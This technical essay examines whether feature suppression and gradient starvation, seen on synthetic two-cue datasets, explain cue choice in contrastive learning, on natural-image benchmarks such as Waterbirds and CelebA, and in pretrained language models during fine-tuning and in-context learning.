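If the loss is indifferent, something else has to decide. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proposes that gradient descent does so by favouring simple solutions, here meaning those with small weights. Its theory covers a linear encoder f and replaces InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss,

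−2·E[f(x)·f(x₊)] + E[(f(x)·f(x₋))²],

where x and x₊ are two views of one image, x₋ is a view of another, and E is the average.

As a simplified case of the argument, suppose the inputs are independent features with mean zero, and the encoder copies some of them to its output. A feature with variance v and weight w, which both views share exactly, adds −2w²v + w⁴v² to the loss. This equals (w²v − 1)² − 1, so the best weight satisfies w² = 1/v, and the feature then lowers the loss by exactly 1, whatever its variance. If the embedding has room for only one of two shared features, the minimum loss is the same whichever one it keeps.

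The weights do differ, because a feature with variance 9 needs w² = 1/9 and a feature with variance 1 needs w² = 1. The encoder with the smallest weights therefore keeps the high-variance feature and drops the other. The paper's first theorem on suppression similarly shows that when the embedding is too small, the smallest-weight minimiser drops the feature that determines the class, although other minimisers keep it. But the explanation depends on gradient descent reaching the smallest-weight minimiser, which the paper does not prove in this setting.

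A second theorem shows that imperfect alterations can suppress the class feature at any embedding size. In the simplified case, a feature whose values in the two views have correlation c lowers the loss by only c². At c = 0.5, that is a quarter of the reduction from a perfectly shared feature. If c = 0, the feature doesn't lower the loss at all, even with a larger embedding.

The two theorems predict different responses to a larger embedding, and the results on Colorful-Moving-MNIST match the second theorem's prediction. With 512 output dimensions, SimCLR's accuracy was 16.0% on the digit and 48.4% on the background, almost the same as with the smaller embedding. One would expect this if crops often miss the digit.

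### Making the matching task harder

Robinson and colleagues also varied how hard it was to tell the positive from the negatives, by lowering the temperature or by sampling more negatives that resemble the anchor. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on Trifeature and left out the usual colour augmentation so that colour stayed a usable cue.

When matching was easy, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Harder matching improved the representation of shape and texture and worsened that of colour. The same trade-off appeared on STL-digits, where copies of an MNIST digit are placed over an STL-10 photograph. Harder matching improved the representation of the photographs and worsened that of the digits. In the easiest settings, probes classified the photographs less accurately after the encoders were trained than before.

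A second theorem of theirs helps explain this trade-off. If the positive and all the negatives have the same shape, shape can't help identify the positive, and every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses shape. Choosing negatives that match the anchor on the cue the encoder already uses forces it to find another cue, but also means that the first no longer helps identify the positive.

They also report that encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss were better at colour and MNIST digits but worse at shape, texture and photographs. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because the encoders were trained at different temperatures but the researchers measured every loss at τ = 0.5. This gave an advantage to the encoders trained at that temperature, which were also the ones that favoured colour.

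To avoid the exchange, Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification. It moves the positive's embedding away from the anchor and the negatives' embeddings towards it, which makes the features the encoder currently uses less helpful. In practice, this means subtracting a small number ε from s₊ and adding ε to every sⱼ. Training then minimises the average of the ordinary loss and the modified one.

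With ε = 0.1, probe accuracy on Trifeature rose for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, accuracy rose only slightly for the photographs and did not fall for the digits. Gains on natural images were small; on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best setting raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%.

Later evidence is less favourable. *Learning the Unlearned* compared implicit feature modification and two other methods with plain SimCLR on Trifeature, on face photographs and on its own CIFAR-MNIST images. It reports that the three methods did better than SimCLR on some tasks, worse on others and worse overall. Its own remedy is to train in stages. According to the summary in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), each anchor's negatives come from the same cluster as the anchor, so they already resemble it on features that the encoder has learned.

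### Comparison with gradient starvation

Contrastive suppression resembles supervised starvation in that learning one cue achieves most of the possible reduction in loss, so learning another gains little. A rough calculation for Trifeature shows how much is left to gain. Among 1,022 negatives, about 102 have the anchor's colour. Suppose an encoder represents only colour and spreads the ten colours as evenly as possible. The table compares its loss with that of the best conceivable encoder, which places the two views of each image together and gives different images a dot product of about 0.

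| Temperature | Share of the possible loss reduction that colour alone achieves | Value of p for the best encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 33% | over 99.9% |

The first column of results agrees with the experiments. At a high temperature, colour alone is enough for most of the possible reduction in loss, and the encoders learn little about shape and texture. At a low temperature, two thirds of the reduction requires distinguishing images of the same colour, and the encoders learn more about shape and texture.

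The last column shows where the resemblance to starvation ends. Robinson and colleagues show that the positive's embedding receives a gradient proportional to 1 − p, the same factor that shrinks in supervised starvation. But at τ = 0.5, where encoders suppress shape and texture most, p averages less than 1% even for the best encoder, so 1 − p stays near 1 throughout training.

Training can still stall there, because large forces can cancel or have no effect. Suppose an encoder gives all red images the same embedding. The loss then puts a lot of weight on separating them, but two identical embeddings of length 1 already have the largest possible dot product. Because a tiny movement in any direction hardly changes this product, the gradient for separating them is close to zero. As with the slab coordinate in LSN, the gradient is small because the output is insensitive, even though the error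 remains large.

Fading may well contribute at low temperatures. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe training SimCLR on CIFAR-10 pictures that each carried a different watermark. By their account, the loss quickly fell to zero, which left little training signal for learning what the pictures showed. This is nearly the same as the example of the chess book with red arrows. By the calculation above, a loss near zero is possible only at a fairly low temperature, unless the batch is tiny.

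Implicit feature modification provides a partial test. Because it shifts every negative by the same amount, it keeps the direction of each anchor's gradient and multiplies its length by c/(p + c(1 − p)), where c = e^(2ε/τ). At τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the gradient becomes about 55 times as large for an anchor that identifies its positive with near certainty (p near 1) and stays almost the same for an anchor that fails (p near 0). The modified loss thus restores gradients that had become small, so the improvement at this temperature is some evidence that small gradients had hindered learning of the features.

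At τ = 0.5, however, the same formula changes no anchor's gradient by more than about 2%. Robinson and colleagues also report an improvement at this setting, which restored gradients can hardly explain. Their results are averages of three runs on a dataset where they found training to be noisy, so the improvement may be due to chance.

The fading of 1 − p also can't explain the pattern in general, because some methods that show it have no negatives and no such factor. BYOL, for example, trains an encoder to predict one view's embedding from the other's. On Colorful-Moving-MNIST, it reached 15.5% on digits and 49.0% on backgrounds, close to SimCLR. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that random bits suppress learning in BYOL too.

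Contrastive learning also differs in that learning one feature can weaken another. In the supervised account, learning the vehicle would not make a network lose the digit it had already learned. With InfoNCE it might, because the embeddings have a fixed length, and a feature that takes up more of that length leaves less for the others. Harder negatives can therefore make the encoder represent the easy cue less well, which fading gradients would not explain.

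A strong probe result for the digit and a weak one for the photograph could therefore come from a faded gradient, a cancelled gradient, an embedding that is too small, or views that don't share the weaker cue. The pattern requires neither labels nor a loss whose gradient fades. A researcher who finds it in a supervised network still has to measure the slopes during training before attributing it to gradient starvation. In a contrastive network, she can start by recording p and by changing the embedding size and the crops separately.

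## Whether the conclusions hold for natural images

Researchers who cite two-cue datasets usually want to draw conclusions about ordinary photographs, such as pictures of birds or faces. Three separate claims might also hold for such photographs.

1. Suppression occurs in natural images.
2. Gradient starvation causes that suppression.
3. A remedy that works on a two-cue dataset also works on natural images.

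Each claim needs its own evidence. As on two-cue datasets, showing suppression requires comparing two training runs, one with an informative easy cue and one without, and showing starvation requires measuring or changing the slopes of the loss. The claim about remedies only requires testing the same methods on both kinds of dataset. This claim could be true even if the other two are false, since balancing the training data may help whatever the cause of the problem.

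### How natural images differ

In a portrait, the pixels that show hair colour also give clues to the person's gender, whereas no pixel in a stacked image carries both cues. This overlap should weaken suppression on the whole, because features a network builds for one cue can be used for the other. But it can make a learned cue harder to separate out afterwards.

In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) used a ten-class version of Dominoes in which the digit matched the label 95% of the time. They swapped each half of the image in turn to measure how much of the network's response came from the photograph. At single locations in the last convolutional layer, the response usually came almost entirely from one half. The network then averaged over all locations, which mixed the two cues.

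Their remedy, deep attention reweighting (DAR), replaces this average with a learned weighting of locations. They train it, together with a new final layer, on 1,000 balanced images, in which the spurious cue does not predict the label. DAR raised the photograph's share of the effect on the output from 69.9% to 95.2%, while last-layer retraining raised it to 81.6%. On Coloured MNIST, where both cues occupy the same pixels, DAR did no better than last-layer retraining. Some remedies may therefore work better on stacked images than on images whose cues overlap.

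The predictivity of each cue is also unknown in natural images. This makes suppression harder to demonstrate, without affecting its strength. If a network follows the background, for example, the object may have been too unclear to classify.

Natural images often contain several easy cues, which should strengthen suppression if gradient starvation causes it. Suppose an easy cue agrees with the label 95% of the time. Once a network has learned the cue and weighs it correctly, the average slope of the loss is 0.095, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. With two such cues that are independent given the label, the average slope falls to about 0.05. With three, it falls to about 0.014, which is lower than with a single cue that agrees 99% of the time.

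Lastly, easy cues in natural images are rarely perfect, which should weaken suppression. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks learned the photographs in Dominoes when only 1% of the digits were wrong. But there must be enough exceptions for a network to learn a general rule from them. In Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. According to Yazdan Parast and colleagues' counts, the other 5% amount to 240 images, few enough for a network to memorise.

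### Dependence on a few directions

Natural images don't come with labelled cues, so Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, defined simplicity bias without naming any cues. Let P be a projection that keeps only a few directions of the input, and let P⊥ keep the rest. A network f shows the bias if two conditions hold.

- For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, f(Px₁ + P⊥x₂) ≈ f(x₁), so the output depends only on the few directions in P.
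- A separate network trained on P⊥x alone reaches high accuracy, so the ignored directions were useful.

The first condition is the randomisation test again, applied to directions instead of halves of an image. Morwani and colleagues used a frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, to turn each picture into 2,048 numbers. They then trained a smaller network, with a single hidden layer of 100 units, on those numbers and took P from the strongest directions in its first layer. Imagenette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, and its binary version has two of them.

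| Dataset | Directions in P | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with P⊥ swapped | Accuracy with P swapped | Second network, trained on P⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 99.0% |

By this definition, the bias appears on natural images as clearly as on MNIST-CIFAR. But a direction can combine several cues, and a linear classifier always depends on exactly one direction of its input, however many cues contribute to it.

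For example, suppose two cues each equal the label plus independent noise, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6. The best classifier gives the less noisy cue four times the weight of the other. The direction it ignores still predicts the label with about 89% accuracy. If these two cues were mixed into 2,048 inputs that otherwise held only noise, the best classifier would meet both conditions for simplicity bias.

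Another of their measurements suggests that something similar happened in the experiments. They measured the correlation between the first and second networks' logits within each class. In their theoretical model, where the features are independent given the label, the logits would be uncorrelated. The correlation was between 0.91 and 0.94 on the three natural datasets and 0.79 on MNIST-CIFAR. The second network therefore seems to have used much of the same information as the first, although two different cues in a natural image can also be correlated.

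On MNIST-CIFAR, the second network scored 99.0%, higher than the 95.4% that GoogLeNet reached on the photographs alone. Unless the pretrained features make the photographs much easier to classify, the second network was probably still using the digit.

The results are good evidence that small networks use few of the available directions, but they don't show that networks ignore a second cue in natural images. They also don't show what the ResNet-50 would have learned from pixels, because its weights never changed.

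Morwani and colleagues also prove a theorem relevant to the cause. It covers infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with cross-entropy on features that are independent given the label. A single threshold on one feature separates the classes, while the other features need more complex rules. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network ends up using only the simple feature. The proof shows that training ends at the classifier with the largest margin, and it does not rely on a fading gradient. The theorem also assumes that the gap between the classes is at least twice as wide on the simple feature as on any other, which gives the simple feature an advantage besides simplicity.

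### Changing the background

Hermann and colleagues instead kept named cues but altered them in realistic pictures. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 1,200 images from Waterbirds, holding the bird's reliability as an indicator of the label at 99% while varying the background's. They tested the networks on images in which the bird and the background indicated different labels.

As the background became more predictive, accuracy on these conflicting images fell sharply, much more than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. If both cues could be read perfectly and were independent given the label, the bird would contribute 4.6 to the logit and a 95% reliable background only 2.9, so the best classifier would follow the bird in every conflict.

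The networks clearly gave the background more weight than that. But the 99% figure holds only if a classifier can identify every bird. A network trained on 1,200 pictures may not be able to, and the background could then be its more reliable cue. The same problem affects the second dataset, CelebA, which consists of celebrity portraits. The task was to predict whether a face had been labelled attractive, with smiling as the other cue, and it is unclear how accurately any classifier could predict the attractiveness label.

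Next, they made the background harder to use by enlarging the bird, removing some of the eight background squares around it, or making the background grey, blurred or noisy. They did at least 500 training runs for each kind of change. Networks generally relied more on the bird when the background was smaller, noisier, blurred or partly missing. This is the best evidence that availability matters in realistic images, as it does in synthetic data.

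However, availability and predictivity are harder to separate in these images. Multiplying a synthetic cue by a constant does not change its predictivity, whereas blurring a lake may make it unrecognisable. Removing all eight squares leaves no background from which to predict anything. Enlarging the bird also makes the bird easier to see, so it changes both cues at once.

These experiments measure reliance, which can occur without suppression. Hermann and colleagues found the same general pattern when they trained only the final layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The other layers were frozen, so the backgrounds could not have stopped the network from learning bird features. The final layer only weighted the existing features differently. They again used squared-error loss, so the pattern isn't specific to cross-entropy.

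### Whether networks fail to learn the core cue

Researchers often use CelebA to test whether a network has learned hair colour or relies on gender. The usual sign that it relies on gender is low accuracy on blond men, who are rare in the training set. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained network scored only 30.6% on its worst group.

Yet the same network had an average accuracy of 95.8%. A rule based only on gender would be right on about 72% of the training images and 50% of the test images, going by the paper's group counts, so the network must have learned a great deal about hair colour.

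The counts also make it unlikely that gender would strongly starve hair colour of gradient. If a network had learned only gender and weighed it correctly, the average slope of the loss would still be about 0.38, not far below its initial 0.5, and would continue to push the network towards learning hair colour.

Even an ideal classifier would make some errors on blond men. If hair and gender are independent given the label, the best classifier for the training data labels a man "blond" only when the evidence from his hair favours that answer by more than about 8.5 to 1. A low score for this group can therefore result from the training proportions combined with some uncertainty about hair, even if the model has learned what blond hair looks like.

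The Waterbirds dataset comes closer to the comparison needed to test for suppression. Chew and Wang trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights and measured accuracy on minority images, where the background is typical of the other kind of bird.

| Training on Waterbirds | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.4% |
| Ordinary, then last-layer retraining | 73.3% |
| Reweighted so that all groups count equally | 75.0% |
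| Subsampled so that all groups are the same size | 75.1% |

A network that used only the background would score 0%, so these networks learned to use the birds even with ordinary training. The 1,000 balanced images that Chew and Wang added to the ordinary training set helped, because they raised the share of conflicting images from about 5% to 9%.

Reweighting and subsampling make the background uninformative during training. If an informative background had kept networks from learning about birds, last-layer retraining should have scored much lower than these two methods. It scored less than two percentage points lower, which suggests little suppression.

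This control is weak, however, because subsampling discards most of the training images, and reweighting gives more weight to the same few minority images, which a network can memorise. A balanced dataset of full size might have produced a much better bird classifier, in which case all four rows would understate what a network could learn from the birds. Because Waterbirds images are composites, an experimenter could settle this by pasting all the same birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, retraining, and fitting the same probe to both networks.

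Izmailov and colleagues found that special methods for protecting minority groups add little to ordinary training on datasets including Waterbirds and CelebA. This fits the view that networks trained on these benchmarks usually represent the core cue but underuse it. The same result could occur if training suppressed the core cue and the special methods failed to prevent this, so a control with unrelated backgrounds is still needed.

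### Spectral decoupling on CelebA

The result that comes closest to testing the starvation claim on natural images also uses CelebA. In *Gradient Starvation*, spectral decoupling, which penalises large logits, raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%. This large gain suggests that a remedy designed around starvation can help outside synthetic data.

But the experiment used a modified penalty with four tuned hyperparameters, whereas the original has only one, its strength. The theory behind the original does not necessarily apply to the modified one. The extra hyperparameters also make it easier to fit the penalty to this dataset.

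Even without these complications, the gain would not show that the network had learned a new feature. Last-layer retraining can't add features, yet Yazdan Parast and colleagues report that it produced a similarly large gain on CelebA, from 30.6% to 88.3%. To show that spectral decoupling works by relieving starvation, researchers would need to train networks with and without the penalty, fit probes for hair colour to both, and find that hair colour is more decodable with the penalty.

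### Do remedies rank the same way?

Two papers from 2026 tested several remedies both on Dominoes and on more realistic datasets. Chew and Wang compared nine methods on six datasets, and in the main experiment they trained from random weights. Four of the methods, including ordinary training, use no information about the spurious cue. Reweighting, subsampling and group DRO use group labels, and group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. The last two methods, last-layer retraining and DAR, use the 1,000 balanced images separately.

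The last two columns of the table give the rank correlation between each dataset and Dominoes, calculated from the accuracies Chew and Wang report. A value of 1 means the methods rank in the same order on both datasets, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Dataset | Minority accuracy, ordinary training | Gain from last-layer retraining | Gain from DAR | Rank correlation, all nine methods | Rank correlation, five methods with extra information |
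|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 8.1 | 11.5 | – | – |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 5.9 | 7.2 | 0.83 | 0.0 |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 5.4 | 9.4 | 0.60 | −0.1 |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 23.4 | 27.3 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 5.4 | 6.6 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 14.1 | 16.7 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

Spawrious consists of generated pictures of dogs against different backgrounds, and Spuco-Animals extends the Waterbirds task to four classes. UrbanCars has two spurious cues, the background and another object in the scene.

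Dominoes ranks methods much as the other five datasets do, mostly because of the gap between methods that receive extra information and methods that don't. Its average rank correlation with the other datasets is 0.81, slightly higher than the average of 0.73 among those five. But among the five methods that receive extra information, the order on Dominoes doesn't predict the order on Waterbirds or Spawrious. For example, subsampling ranks last of these methods on Dominoes but first on Spawrious.

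The order of these five methods changes even within Dominoes. When Chew and Wang lowered the match between digit and label from 95% to 90%, group DRO fell from second place to fifth, and the rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.1. Many of the differences between methods are small compared with the variation across each method's three runs. On Dominoes at 95%, DAR scored 79.0% and group DRO scored 78.9%, but group DRO's standard deviation was 1.9 points.

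The size of a gain also transfers poorly between datasets. Last-layer retraining adds about 8 percentage points on Dominoes, 5 on CelebA and 23 on Spuco-Animals. Ordinary training gives almost the same score on Dominoes and Waterbirds, but the gain from DAR is considerably larger on Dominoes.

The second comparison, by Yazdan Parast and colleagues, reports worst-group accuracy on Dominoes for only four methods, all starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. DaC combines parts of different images to create new training examples. HSFM, their own method, keeps the network frozen and adjusts the representations of some training images so that a final layer trained on them does better on difficult examples. The MetaShift dataset tests whether networks can recognise cats and dogs in surroundings that did not appear in training.

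| Method | Dominoes | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.6% | 74.6% | 30.6% | 64.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.0% | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| DaC | 89.2% | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| HSFM | 90.4% | 93.1% | 89.2% | 77.2% |

All three remedies beat ordinary training on every dataset. They rank in the same order on CelebA as on Dominoes, but on MetaShift DaC comes first and last-layer retraining last. Last-layer retraining probably does poorly on MetaShift because it trains on the validation images, and MetaShift has only 81 of them. Dominoes has almost 2,000, so it does not reveal this weakness.

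A useful method can also score poorly on Dominoes for reasons that have little to do with how networks choose between cues. DDB creates extra training images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It scored 81.2% on MetaShift, the best result in the comparison, and 93.0% on Waterbirds. Yazdan Parast and colleagues give no Dominoes score for it, but they note that the generator works poorly on such small, artificial pictures.

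The two papers report very different baselines on CelebA, 90.8% and 30.6%. Chew and Wang average accuracy over all minority images, add balanced images to the ordinary training set, and stop training when minority accuracy on the validation images is highest. Yazdan Parast and colleagues report accuracy on the single worst group. Comparing scores from different papers therefore requires checking both the metric and the training data.

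The two papers report Dominoes scores for eleven methods in total, but only ordinary training and last-layer retraining appear in both. Each paper introduces the method that scores best on Dominoes in its own comparison. These results suggest that a remedy with access to balanced data or group labels will usually help on both kinds of dataset, but they are too limited to justify choosing between such remedies by their Dominoes scores.

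Neither comparison tests a remedy for starvation on both kinds of dataset. Chew and Wang trained networks with spectral decoupling on Spuco-Animals, which improved the results of both last-layer retraining and DAR. This suggests that the networks learned better features, which is more relevant to starvation than a gain in worst-group accuracy alone. Repeating the experiment on Dominoes and recording the slopes would show whether the same mechanism could operate in both datasets.

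### What a testbed needs to show

One defense of two-cue datasets is that a testbed only has to show that a mechanism is possible. The slab experiments show that suppression is possible, whatever natural images are like. *Gradient Starvation* similarly limits the aim of its experiments to demonstrating the phenomenon and its consequences, rather than achieving the best accuracy.

But this defence makes the result much less interesting. A possible mechanism need not be common or strong. It might have nothing to do with why a pneumonia detector fails at a new hospital, and a remedy for it might not help there. Someone who relies on this defence can't also cite MNIST-CIFAR as the explanation for such failures.

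The defence also leaves open whether suppression is harmful. *Gradient Starvation* points out that when training and test data share a dominant feature, starvation may prevent a network from learning weaker features that would lead to overfitting. On a natural dataset of that kind, removing the suppression could lower accuracy.

The equations for a two-cue classifier already show that gradient starvation is possible. Accuracy on Dominoes adds nothing to this unless someone also shows that a fading gradient caused that accuracy.

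A testbed can support a stronger claim if it yields predictions that could fail on natural images. For example, if starvation is important, adding a second imperfect shortcut to photographs should make the core cue less decodable, even if the first shortcut stays equally predictive. An experimenter could test this by adding either one or two small coloured marks to photographs, each matching the label 95% of the time, and comparing how well probes decode the object in the two cases. The photographs would still be natural, but the experimenter would have full control over the shortcuts.

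## Whether the conclusions hold for large pretrained models

Most of the networks discussed so far had to learn both cues from the two-cue dataset. A pretrained model has already trained on a large general collection of text or images, so it may represent the harder cue before the two-cue task begins. If it does, the task can hardly stop the model from learning that cue, but it can still affect whether the model's output comes to depend on it.

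An inductive bias is a preference among rules that fit the same data. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. We therefore can't infer which cue a pretrained network would use from an MNIST-CIFAR result for a network trained from scratch.

Suppression during pretraining and cue choice afterwards also require different evidence. To show suppression, a researcher would have to pretrain the model twice, since the usual test compares two training runs. Studying cue choice takes far less compute because it requires only a finished model and a small two-cue dataset, and most of the evidence below is of this kind.

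### What gradient starvation predicts

The predictions depend on which weights the two-cue task can change. Suppose a researcher freezes the pretrained model and fits only a linear layer on its representation. Starvation can then keep the layer's weight on one cue small, but it cannot change the representation. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, the cue that was three times as strong supplied 4.5 of a margin of 5. That calculation depends on how strong each cue is in the representation, not on how complex it was in the original image or sentence. If pretraining has made the hard cue three times as strong as the easy one, the hard cue supplies 4.5 of the margin and starves the easy cue.

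In full fine-tuning, all the weights can change, and a head start matters a great deal. In the earlier model with two hidden units, both cues started with a contribution of 0.001 to the logit, and the easy cue's input was twice as large as the hard cue's. When the easy cue's contribution reached 5, the hard cue's was only 0.07. If pretraining had raised the hard cue's starting contribution to 0.1, with everything else the same, the hard cue would contribute about 3.7 and the easy cue about 1.3 by the time the margin reached 5.

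So starvation favours whichever cue the model relies on first. Pretraining can determine which cue that is, and it isn't always the one with the simpler rule. But if a probe decodes the hard cue less accurately after fine-tuning than before, something other than starvation must have weakened the cue's representation, since a shrinking gradient leaves existing weights unchanged.

In in-context learning, a user puts a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt, and the model labels a new input by continuing the text. Its weights don't change. Because no loss gradient acts on the examples, gradient starvation on the two-cue task can't explain which cue the model uses. Starvation could only have acted earlier, during pretraining or fine-tuning.

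### Fine-tuning on paired cues in text

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, built 20 two-cue datasets of English sentences. Each label marks whether the sentence is grammatical. The core cue is the grammatical rule, such as agreement between a verb and its subject. The spurious cue is a surface property that accompanies the grammatical sentences in training, such as greater length or an opening word like "often". They fine-tuned four language models from 2018 and 2019 (BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2) and a smaller recurrent network with pretrained GloVe word vectors.

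Each experiment began with 2,000 sentences in which the two cues agreed. The researchers then added sentences that had the spurious cue but broke the rule, and these made up between 0% and 50% of the training set. At 1%, the spurious cue has a predictivity of 99%, and only about 20 sentences contradict it.

They measured how easily the model picks up each cue separately, using the cue's minimum description length. This is the number of bits needed to transmit the cue's value for every sentence using a classifier that keeps learning as more data arrives. A model that picks up the cue quickly needs few bits. The relative ease of the core cue is the spurious cue's bits divided by the core cue's.

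The easier the core cue was by this measure, the fewer contradicting sentences a model needed to follow the rule almost perfectly. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the GloVe network and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core cue was easier than the spurious one, T5 followed the rule even if no training sentence contradicted the spurious cue.

BERT and T5 learned all 20 rules with over 99% accuracy when tested on the core cue in isolation. So when they failed with both cues present, the spurious cue had kept them from using a rule they could learn. Lovering and colleagues did not probe the fine-tuned models, so the rule may have been unlearned or only outweighed by the spurious cue.

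The study provides less evidence about what the models had learned before fine-tuning. Lovering and colleagues describe their measure as the "extractability" of a cue after pretraining, but they trained all of the model's weights to calculate it. A low figure shows that the model learns the cue quickly, which it could do without fully representing the cue beforehand. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a cue.

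They ran a similar experiment on a recurrent network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious cue was the presence of the number 2. When the core cue was the presence of the number 1, the network learned to use it even if only 0.1% of the examples contradicted the spurious cue. When the core cue was a match between the first and last numbers, the network failed to do so even with many such examples.

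The rule's difficulty may explain much of this failure, which looks like strong suppression. The rule's description length was about 398 kilobits for 200,000 examples, whereas sending the labels without a classifier would take only 200 kilobits. The network must therefore have learned the rule very slowly even without a competing cue.

### How more pretraining changes the preferred cue

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic cues with one of five surface cues. One linguistic cue is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and one surface cue is whether the sentence contains "the".

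Both cues predict the label perfectly in the basic version of each task. In other versions, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences have labels that match the linguistic cue but not the surface cue. The test sentences come from different templates, and the two cues always predict opposite labels for them.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of contradicting sentences at which the linguistic cue began to win |
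|---|---|
| 1 million | no complete shift, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | mixed preferences even at 0% |

The models with less pretraining could still learn most of the linguistic cues. In control tasks with only one informative cue, nearly all models did well, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble recognising adjectives and one type of sentence construction.

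These controls also fine-tuned the whole model, so success does not always show that the cue was already represented. The evidence is better for irregular past-tense verbs, because the test sentences used verbs that did not occur in the fine-tuning data. The model must therefore have learned during pretraining which of those verbs were irregular. For this cue at least, Warstadt and colleagues have good grounds to conclude that models learn to represent a cue long before they learn to prefer it.

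The results also show how much pretraining affects which cues are easier to learn. Checking for the word "the" is about as simple as a rule can be, but RoBERTa-base usually relied on a grammatical cue instead, even when no training sentence contradicted the simpler rule. The models did rely much more on one surface cue, title-style capitalisation, than on the linguistic cues, but they made little use of sentence length.

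This pattern fits the calculation about head starts, because the fine-tuning data was the same for every model while the starting weights differed. But the models also differed in size, because the researchers tried smaller ones to prevent overfitting on the small pretraining sets. Warstadt and colleagues also didn't record the slopes of the loss, so their experiment doesn't test starvation. The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words is imperfect too, because RoBERTa-base came from a different research group and was also trained on news, web pages and stories, while the other models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books.

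### Choosing a cue from sixteen examples

In-context learning isolates selection most cleanly, because the model's weights are the same whichever cue it uses. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 16 labelled texts. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 texts in which the two cues disagreed.

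Each task paired a dataset's usual label, such as sentiment, with an alternative cue, such as length, punctuation or the presence of a certain word. Both models, davinci and text-davinci-002, were strongly biased towards sentiment over most of its alternatives. On tasks with pairs of sentences, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, davinci, the base model, tended to use shallow cues such as shared words. But text-davinci-002, which had also been trained to follow instructions, was biased towards the usual label.

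Davinci's preference shows that a model can favour a shallow cue without any gradient updates on the two-cue data. Starvation earlier in training could still be the cause. Si and colleagues also cite theoretical arguments that transformers implicitly perform gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. If so, something like starvation might occur while the model processes the prompt, but this would need separate evidence.

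They also tried to steer the models towards a chosen cue. The table gives the share of test texts that the models labelled by the alternative cue, averaged over cues and datasets.

| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ambiguous examples | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words related to the alternative cue | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction to use the alternative cue | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
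| Half of the examples contradict the usual label | 65.5% | 51.6% |

In the last row, the alternative cue is right on all 16 examples and the usual label on only eight, so the usual label no longer predicts the correct answer. Text-davinci-002 still followed the alternative cue only about half the time. In the fine-tuning experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, contradicting sentences in 1% of the data were enough to shift most models, but that 1% was 100 sentences, far more than the 16 examples in a prompt here.

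This prompt also comes close to the control needed for a claim of suppression, because only one cue is informative. The low scores suggest that the models could not learn some of the alternative cues, probably including sentence length, from so few examples in any case. When the usual label was whether one sentence follows from another, text-davinci-002 followed length in 27.3% of conflicts with ambiguous examples and 40.1% with contradicting ones.

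Genre is a much clearer case of a cue that the model could recognise but usually did not use. With ambiguous examples, text-davinci-002 classified texts by genre (government document or fiction) in only 28.7% of conflicts. The figure rose to 95.5% when the labels were words related to genre instead of 0 and 1. No weights changed, so the model must already have been able to recognise genre, although an experimenter who saw only the first result might have concluded that it could not.

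The researchers ran these tests in January 2023 on models that are now several generations old. The particular preferences they found may not hold for current models, but the test design would work just as well on them.

### Suppression during pretraining

When a pretrained model fails a test, the cause might be feature suppression during pretraining. *Learning the Unlearned* argues this for CLIP, an OpenAI model trained with a contrastive loss to match images with their captions. CLIP's embeddings of a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right are very similar. The paper interprets this as feature suppression and proposes multistage contrastive learning as a remedy.

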